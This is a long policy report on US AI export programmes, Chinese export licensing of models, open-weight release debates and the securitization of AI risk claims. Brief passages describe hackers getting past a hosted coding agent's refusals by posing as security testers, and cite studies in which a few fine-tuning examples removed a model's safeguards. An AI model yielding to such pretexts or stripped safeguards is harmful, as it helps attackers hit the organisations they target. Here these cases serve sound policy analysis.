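While the Commerce Department was blocking foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, another part of the department was collecting proposals from companies that wanted help selling American AI abroad. Proposals were due on 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic. The sales programme rests on its own security argument, that if Americans withhold their technology, the rest of the world will build on China's.

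### From the AI Action Plan to 33 export packages

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan says that open-weight models have strategic value because they could become global standards. It leaves the decision to publish weights to developers, but calls on the government to create a supportive environment for those that do. It also asks the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, as MeriTalk reports. A full-stack package includes chips, data tools, models, security and finished applications. The administration combined export promotion with restrictions from the start, since the same plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls against rivals.

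President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on the same day to set up the export programme. It aimed to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop. It also aimed to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

Commerce launched the programme in October 2025 and began taking proposals in April 2026. Assistant Secretary David Fogel told Congress in July that it had received 78, about three times as many as officials had expected. "This is a race America has to win," he said, according to IANS's *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*. On 16 November, Commerce chose 33 groups of companies. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies, since several lead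 more than one group. By the time of the selection, the administration was calling AI "super intelligence" and had renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program.

American officials will offer a chosen group's package to foreign buyers, and the group gets priority when it applies for export licences and federal financing, but being chosen does not itself bring any sales. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to form a group for a single deal and supply only the parts the buyer needs. The Foreign Commercial Service, which runs the programme overseas, has about 200 staff and works in roughly a third of American diplomatic posts.

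No group appears to have announced a sale under the programme by early December. The large agreements so far are mostly about chips. On 23 November, Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company can receive 100,000 of them, and the rest can go to American companies' data centres in Qatar. The Biden-era rule would by default have limited a country in Qatar's position to about 50,000 H100s over three years, with separate allowances for approved data-centre companies. Commerce attached conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks.

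The United Arab Emirates accepted a more expensive condition. It has to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spends on AI infrastructure at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. It also agreed to limit its cooperation with China.

Critics doubt that the export programme changes much. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned on 11 June, the day before the order against Anthropic, that the programme could become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway, and argued that officials should use it for strategic ends instead. The Qatar deal is inconclusive evidence, because Qatar was already an eager buyer, but Washington obtained security conditions that an ordinary seller might not have demanded.

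### Whose technology the world builds on

The administration's main argument is that users abroad will come to depend on somebody's AI, and that it should be America's. China is a serious competitor. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were built on Qwen.

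These figures probably overstate China's position. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may care more about price than most buyers, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. Download counts also include people who try a model once.

A more basic objection is that downloading a model creates little dependence. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of Qwen on a server in Nairobi. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights suit governments because a vendor cannot take them away. If so, China has gained less leverage from a billion downloads than American officials fear, and the United States would gain equally little from its own open models.

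Supporters of the policy can reply that dependence develops in other ways. Engineers who build tools around one family of models tend to adopt its next version, which may come with conditions. The largest open models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to serve it, so most users will rent access from a cloud company. If that company is American, a Chinese model can bring revenue to American data centres. In a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, nearly half of the companies ran most of their live products on open-weight models, mainly through American providers or on their own hardware.

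The argument about dependence applies best to hosted models, which the provider can change or withdraw. But a foreign government that understands this has a good reason not to rely on them.

### Defenders abroad, and more of them

Allies also need strong models to defend themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and collecting passwords, although only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Models have helped defenders too. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, already known to attackers, in the widely used database software SQLite, and developers patched it before anyone could exploit it. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that a country without access could face attackers with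 near-frontier models while its defenders have nothing comparable.

The attack that Anthropic disclosed also supports restriction, because the hackers used a hosted American model. They got around its refusals by pretending to be security testers. Every new market gives such hackers more accounts to hide among. Most defenders also have more basic needs than better models, since successful intrusions still usually exploit old software and weak passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a country with little money to get more protection from fixing those than from training a model.

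Developers can partly answer this objection by checking who their customers are, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do for their strongest cyber tools. A Danish power company can pass such a check as easily as an American one. The defence argument is therefore a good reason to include allies among the trusted partners, but a weaker one for unrestricted release.

A related argument is that more defenders with good models will find more flaws. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and others made this case for open-weight models in a joint statement on 24 July 2026. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to simulate and detect attacks, and that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect.

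Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that finding flaws is easier than fixing them, since volunteer maintainers could not keep up with the reports. Open weights also let attackers remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites UK AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes. But he argues that closed models have the same weakness if the provider lets customers train them further. In one experiment, researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. However, a provider can watch for such training and stop it, which nobody can do once the weights are on an attacker's computer.

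Having more people look for software flaws helps most when they can also fix what they find. A bank in São Paulo that runs an open model over its own code can fix the flaws itself, without adding to volunteer maintainers' backlog or showing its code to an American company.

### Paying for the next model

Sales abroad also help pay for research. At the faster of the growth rates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the cost of a training run would rise from $300 million to about $1 billion after one year and $3.7 billion after two. American developers depend on investors for much of this money, and investors want to see growing sales. A government that cuts off foreign customers therefore risks slowing its own country's developers.

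But this argument doesn't support every kind of export. A developer earns money from hosted access but usually earns nothing when somebody downloads its weights. Chinese companies have won users by publishing weights "at the cost of revenue", according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The money from Qatar's chips will go first to chipmakers. Paying customers can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, so some of the revenue comes from the same rivals it is meant to help developers outpace.

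Open models can still bring in revenue indirectly. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and cloud companies can charge for hosting a model that another developer released for free. These benefits explain why several of the companies that signed the July statement support open weights, but a developer whose only product is the model gains little from them. For that developer, the revenue argument favours selling hosted access as widely as possible without releasing the weights.

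### Two American open-weight releases

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, on 5 August 2025, two weeks after the Action Plan. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, OpenAI tested the larger model by training it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, the model did not reach the "High" level on OpenAI's own risk scale, and the company concluded that the release would add little to what existing open models could do.

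OpenAI's test was sensible, but it also shows the limits of the policy. A company can safely publish a model if attackers already have something about as good, but then foreign users probably have it too. A model good enough to win those users back is more likely to fail the test.

In mid-2026, almost a year after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Chinese models still handled most of OpenRouter's traffic. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, US government testers called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model". Releasing gpt-oss alone did not reverse the shift to Chinese models, though a steady series of American releases might do better.

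Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026, too late to affect those figures. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used the release to urge the United States to lower its barriers to open models. His argument follows from the Action Plan, since American models cannot become the standard if developers hesitate to publish them. But the formal barriers were already low. The 2025 export rule exempted published weights and nobody enforced it, and the federal review of new models is voluntary. Uncertainty about whether officials will object after a release may deter developers more. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours when officials objected, but a company cannot withdraw weights it has already published. Meta can also afford to publish its weights more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it earns most of its money from advertising.

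### Allies after the June shutdown

The sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave America's allies reason to doubt the offer. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France raised the matter at a lunch attended by Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, this would damage the American companies as well as the economies building on their models. In India, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) predicted that restricted access would add to the debate about AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on.

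Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the episode that the producing country can now revoke access to the best models without notice, even from allies, and that most countries cannot avoid this by training their own. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China. The European Union plans four or five large computing centres with about 100,000 chips each, which together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000.

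Britain is investing in domestic AI, but its users still lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 and another £500 million to back domestic AI firms. A group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts. A cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

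Most of these plans were under way before the eighteen-day shutdown, which seems to have strengthened the case for them more than it changed them. There is little public evidence that any government altered its budget because of it. Building AI at home also provides less independence than it appears to. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects counted by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and most of those partners are American.

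Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper protection. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a country can buy enough computing power to run existing models for its government and essential services. They say it should store the weights of an open model locally, practise switching to it, and use at least two outside suppliers, preferably from different countries. This fallback would be weaker than the best hosted model but good enough for much routine defensive work, such as sorting security alerts.

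Commerce soon withdrew the June order, so it may have been an aberration. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The American government itself follows similar advice. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum told its national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

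For many countries, the obvious fallback is a Chinese open-weight model, but this has its own risk. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that could cover some of the country's most capable models. Copies already stored abroad would keep working, but their owners might not get the next version.

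### Whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models

Reports in July 2026 that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models divided the American industry. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the White House and the Commerce Department to keep those models available to American developers. The association accepted stricter rules for government and critical systems if a company in a hostile country controls or remotely operates the model. It saw no need for stricter rules when an American company runs a downloaded copy on its own servers and the model's developer has no access to that copy.

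The distinction is useful because a hosted Chinese service receives its users' data, while a local copy doesn't have to send anything abroad. A local copy could still have hidden faults, so testing it would be reasonable. The July joint statement also supported open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the signatories when it was first published, and that same week both were in Washington arguing the opposite about Chinese models.

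The administration does not appear to have imposed a general restriction by early December. A ban would raise costs for American start-ups that use these models, while foreign competitors could keep using them. It would also weaken the American sales pitch to allies, because officials would be telling them not to fear dependence on the United States while limiting the main alternative.

### Release to allies, denial to rivals

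In November the administration again pursued both policies. On 15 November the BIS announced its restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the next day Commerce named the 33 export groups. Officials see no contradiction, because they want friendly countries to buy American technology and China to go without it. How well this works depends on what the United States exports.

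| What is exported | Can Washington choose who gets it? | Can it withdraw access later? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Largely, through licences, though smugglers evade them | It can stop new shipments but rarely recover old ones |
| Hosted model for named partners | Yes | Yes, one partner at a time |
| Hosted model on general sale | Only roughly, because nationality is hard to check | Yes, but perhaps only for everyone at once |
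| Open-weight model | No | No |

The two policies are therefore compatible for chips and for models restricted to a short list of approved users. They conflict over open weights, which the Action Plan supports and which anyone can download, including a Chinese military laboratory.

Even chip controls affect friendly countries, because Chinese companies buy and rent chips through them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule requires licences for chips going to the United Arab Emirates, which had already accepted American terms, with an exception for preapproved companies. Chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the rule's two approved categories and may face immediate disruption. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government also threatens countries that tolerate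 evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

The June order applied to a British ministry as much as to a Chinese one, so it did not follow the principle of release to allies. Neither did the reported request in September to keep new models from Britain's official testers. The technology did not force either decision, and Washington could choose differently.

Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions, and enforceable guarantees of continued access written into the export packages. The support Commerce has announced for the 33 groups does not appear to include such a guarantee. After an order like the one in June, a foreign hospital that had bought one of the packages could keep its chips and software, but it could lose access to any hosted American model in the package the same evening.

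## Chinese state control of AI developers and their releases

Since 2023 the Chinese government has required companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public, mainly to control what the chatbots write. It let the same companies publish their model weights worldwide with little interference. In October 2026 it proposed export licences for the most advanced models, and exporters must already register while officials finish the rules.

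### Permission to serve the Chinese public

In 2023 China's internet regulator and chief online censor, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other agencies. The measures require a security assessment and registration for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and officials treat public chatbots as such services.

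The company first tests its own product against a technical standard from February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and must find at least 96 per cent acceptable. They then ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics.

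The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, where officials run their own tests before passing the application to Beijing. This is legally a filing, but it works as a licence because a company that needs one cannot lawfully launch without it. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The tests mostly concern content, so a model that is excellent at attacking networks could still pass if its answers to the test questions were acceptable.

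The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company offers only abroad. They also do not mention open weights. Anyone who runs a public chatbot on downloaded weights in mainland China needs a registration, but users elsewhere do not. Chinese content rules can still affect users abroad, because developers train their models to avoid forbidden subjects and the published weights retain that training. Foreign users can undo that training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

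### Company sales, researchers and chips

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore and makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). In April 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Reuters' unnamed sources said the authorities were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

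The planning agency relied on its power to review investments. The October proposal would give the government another legal basis, because it treats a change of control from a Chinese to a foreign owner as an export of the company's technology. ChinaTalk concludes that this would codify the Manus case in export law, and that start-ups could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving their headquarters.

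Controls on researchers are harder to verify. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to the company's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the government does not appear to have published any such rule. By July 2026 *The Straits Times* was reporting that China had expanded travel curbs to leading AI staff at private firms. Travel limits keep a country's own experts from taking their knowledge abroad, unlike American deemed-export law, which keeps technology from foreigners already in the United States.

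The state also influences which chips developers buy. In July 2025 the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Later press reports, again citing unnamed sources, said that officials had told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips and state-funded data centres to use Chinese ones. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek had tried, failed, and gone back to Nvidia chips for the training. If that is right, official advice about hardware delayed the model's release, although no official wanted to stop it.

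### From private talks to a draft export list

In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had spent a month talking with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models. The talks covered closed and open models, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had also discussed restricting who could invest in AI start-ups and making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law.

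On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020, the government added algorithms to the same catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

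The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations. This is the threshold from the American rule of 2025, and the largest Chinese training runs so far have used about a fifth of that, according to ChinaTalk.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models pass this test, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.
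- It ranks among the world's top ten, on measures that include performance, safety and how much people use it.

The last condition could cover a fairly small model simply because it is popular. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and ranking organisations often disagree.

Training data can also subject a model to export controls, even if the data never leave China. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary by a Chinese law firm, explains that the draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence unless such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer meets further conditions.

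Six of the 23 AI entries are outright bans. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists as one of these AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence if it met specified benchmarks. The two entries cover much of what made Claude Mythos Preview alarming.

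The October announcement confirms the substance of the July report but does not mention the ideas about leaks and investors, which still rest on a single unnamed source. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* relays a state-media account that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies, which fits the meetings Reuters described. MOFCOM, the planning agency and the three companies did not respond to Reuters, and nobody appears to have denied the report since. In mid-November the catalogue changes were still proposals.

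### What exporters must already do

The registration requirement took effect the day it was announced. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner. The requirement also covers exports already under way. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks the government wants the data before it decides what to license.

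Registration has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing models. On 23 October, a social media account run by the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and upcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

Once the catalogue is final, whether a model needs a licence will depend on how it reaches foreign users. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints MOFCOM's answers to questions about this.

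| How people abroad would use a restricted model | What the developer would need |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or other hosted service | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Possibly an automatic licence |
| From a copy on a foreign company's servers | Ordinary licence |

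Under the Chinese draft, as under the American rule of 2025, who owns the servers matters more than where they are. But the American rule left developers free to publish model weights, while the Chinese draft exempts only technology that is already public. A developer would therefore need a licence before publishing a new restricted model, even if officials granted licences automatically.

MOFCOM says companies will be able to export as soon as they report, but no procedure for automatic technology licences exists yet. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that automatic licences for importing goods usually take ten working days. He expects officials to monitor open releases without obstructing them, but says they could later use the same mechanism to delay or block one. He also could not tell whether a licence would be needed for tools like DeepInfer, software that makes models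 run faster, which DeepSeek published four days after the announcement.

Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies. If officials decided that a new open-weight model fell under the prohibition on malicious code, its developer could not lawfully publish it at all. Whatever its motives, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro less likely to meet the prohibition's thresholds by removing cyber material from the model's training data.

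### Why Beijing has favoured open release

Publishing weights attracts foreign users who would not trust a Chinese company with their data, and ChinaTalk also credits it with making Chinese models better known. Beijing welcomes the spread of these models, which American officials fear. China's Ministry of Commerce promises extra help with exports to members of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization and says it wants to help poorer countries build their own AI capacity.

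Open release also makes the shortage of chips less of an obstacle. A company that sells hosted access needs enough chips to serve every customer, but when a company publishes its weights, whoever runs the model supplies the chips. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. Foreign users can therefore adopt a Chinese model even if its developer has barely enough computing power for its own research.

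Openness also brings prestige. Colville observes that Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, the leading state news outlets, use OpenRouter's rankings to show how popular Chinese models are abroad. Openness helps the government in disputes with Washington as well. When American security agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September, MOFCOM called the charge groundless. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that MOFCOM said American companies were free to use China's open models and had themselves distilled them. The government would find that argument harder to make if the models were closed to foreigners.

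### What could change the calculation

The most obvious reason for Beijing to restrict open weights would be a belief that they endanger China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, expects Beijing will have to accept that some models are dangerous, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Two of Reuters' sources said officials were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security firm 360, has publicly argued that China needs its own Mythos. If a Chinese company built such a model and published the weights, attackers could use it against Chinese power grids and banks as easily as against American ones.

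Kimi K3 probably did not reach that point, since it completed UK AISI's simulated network attack only once in ten attempts. But Chinese legal experts are already discussing how to handle a model that does. At a round table in May, they proposed requiring only a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Their proposal would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, so the idea is respectable, but the government has not necessarily adopted it.

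Beijing also gains less from open models if foreign users reject them for political reasons. In October the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. One such order matters little while start-ups and other governments keep downloading the models, but similar bans in many countries would weaken the case for open release. A plentiful supply of chips would also weaken it, because developers could then run the models for foreign customers themselves. So would a Chinese model that led the world, because releasing it would give competitors methods they did not already have.

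For now, the draft may encourage more openness. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final, because technology that is already public would be exempt. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, all of which would exceed the proposed threshold.

### How the controls compare with America's

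The largest difference between Chinese and American control is political censorship. A Chinese developer has to satisfy officials about what its model writes on politics and history before releasing it to the public in China. The American interventions of 2026 concerned cyber abilities. A federal test of political content would probably violate the First Amendment.

On exports, China states its legal basis more clearly than Lutnick did in his June letter to Anthropic. Its announcement cites the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade, and anyone could comment on the draft until 15 November. The draft also explicitly exempts hosted access, which Lutnick's order cut off. But MOFCOM has kept considerable discretion, because it can require registration in further situations just by issuing a notice. This power resembles the American is-informed letter.

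Neither the US nor the Chinese government is consistently open about what it does. The White House has not published its framework for reviewing models, while China's commerce ministry has published numerical thresholds for most of the AI technologies it wants to control. But China's travel limits, its advice on chips and its meetings with developers are known mainly from unnamed sources.

Chinese companies seem to influence rules mostly before they are final. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng said that the October draft reflected several requests from companies and that officials had adjusted some thresholds since an earlier version, according to UDN. American developers also help design the federal review, but they can sue the government too, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designations. No Chinese AI developer appears to have sued over these controls, and doing so would be very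 risky for a company that depends on the state for registration, export licences and permission to sell itself abroad.

### Talks with Washington

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, suggested the talks would go better if the governments discussed chip exports separately.

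China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as possible subjects.

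In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Such an exchange would not commit either country to withhold a model that did badly in testing. Neither government appears to have published the results of a November round of talks or any agreement that limits releases.

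The dialogue has also become a forum for complaints. After the American order against Chinese AI in federal agencies, MOFCOM accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and urged it to make good use of the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The two governments share one stated worry. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that in October MOFCOM justified its controls partly by the danger that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might acquire AI that writes malicious code. Bessent had described the purpose of the talks in similar terms in May. If the governments took that aim seriously, they would have to discuss open weights, which any criminal can download and which both governments officially encourage.

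## When security and commercial interest favour the same secrecy

A developer that keeps a dangerous model secret may also be protecting its business. Secrecy makes a model harder to copy, and a warning about the model's power is good publicity for the developer. Outsiders then have to judge the developer's motives as well as the danger, often without seeing the evidence.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

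In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde studied how leaders turn an ordinary issue into a security issue, a process they called securitization. In E-International Relations' account, a speaker first presents something as a threat to the survival of a "referent object", the thing to be protected, such as a state or an economy. If the audience accepts the claim, leaders can then break normal rules and take emergency measures. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the threat can be military, environmental, economic, societal or political.

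The three scholars compared such claims to promises, which people make just by saying the words. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* adds that it helps to ask whose security a speaker means, because a threat rarely affects everyone equally.

The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fits most of this description. Howard Lutnick warned that foreign military intelligence might use the models, and lawyers knew of no precedent for the measure he took. But the audience hardly mattered, because the order took effect before Congress or outside researchers had heard the reasons. The theory explains public persuasion better than it explains decisions a few officials make in private.

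The theory's founders saw security as a failure of normal politics because emergency measures bypass the usual debate. On this view, someone can believe a model is dangerous and still object to how the government restricts it.

### Why a sincere warning can look like a convenient one

A company that fears its model and one that wants an excuse for secrecy will both describe the danger in strong terms. Both will also withhold the details, the first because the details could help an attacker and the second because they might not support the claim. Many companies will have both motives.

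What a company gives up is better evidence of its motive than what it says. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to be using the danger as a pretext. If secrecy is profitable, both kinds of company will choose it, and the observer learns nothing from the choice. Now suppose secrecy costs $200 million, and that six in ten sincere companies would accept the loss but only one in ten of the others would. If the company accepts it, the observer should now think it about 86 per cent likely to be sincere. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning suggests five questions to ask about any such decision:

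1. Would the company have withheld the model or information anyway, for business reasons?
2. Did it lose money?
3. Did it let outsiders check its claims?
4. Did it release what it had withheld once the stated danger passed?
5. Did the restriction burden rivals more than the company itself?

The answers are evidence about a company's motives but not about how dangerous its model is, because a company may be right or wrong about the danger whether it is sincere or selfish.

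Critics distrusted the developers' warnings well before the events of 2026. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects arguments that talk of AI threatening human survival makes companies' products look powerful, attracts investment, gives executives influence over regulation, and lets companies appear to support regulation while steering it away from less powerful products. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements about dangerous cyber abilities spread "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old marketing tactic, because developers need to raise enormous sums for training.

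*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that companies in any profitable market promote their products and lobby for favourable rules, so warnings about survival may not be the cause of this behaviour. This is a fair reply to the general charge, but any particular company's decisions still need checking one by one.

### GPT-2: nine months of staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. None of these uses threatened anyone's survival, so the warning was not securitization in the strict sense. OpenAI first published a version 8 per cent of the full size, then larger ones in May and August, and the complete model in November.

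Some people accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 to get attention. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses the accusation, though its author, a former OpenAI intern who had built similar systems, was "pretty shocked" by how well the model wrote. Publicity was useful to OpenAI at the time. It set up a profit-making arm a month after the announcement, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it had no sales of the model to protect.

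OpenAI also allowed some outside scrutiny. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes its agreements with four research organisations. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, so publishing the full model seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI published both results, although the second was an argument against release. However, it had chosen the four partners itself.

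OpenAI released the full model after finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was limited evidence, because the people OpenAI was watching did not yet have the full model. But by then the delay offered less protection, since other groups had published larger models and students had reproduced GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the announcement had caused the online discussion of misuse they observed, so the warning may have interested some of the people it was meant to protect against.

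Opinion was divided on whether OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers have to consider how people will misuse what they publish. The Gradient also ran an appeal to OpenAI to publish the model. The evidence about OpenAI's motives is fairly favourable, because the company had no obvious business reason to withhold the model and ended the restriction as planned.

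### GPT-4: secrecy about the method

Four years later OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said the secrecy about GPT-4 was mainly meant to stop rivals from quickly copying it, according to *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (Kahn, 2023). He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him telling another publication that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". It also suggests that OpenAI may have had a third motive, because details of the training data could have helped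 copyright holders sue.

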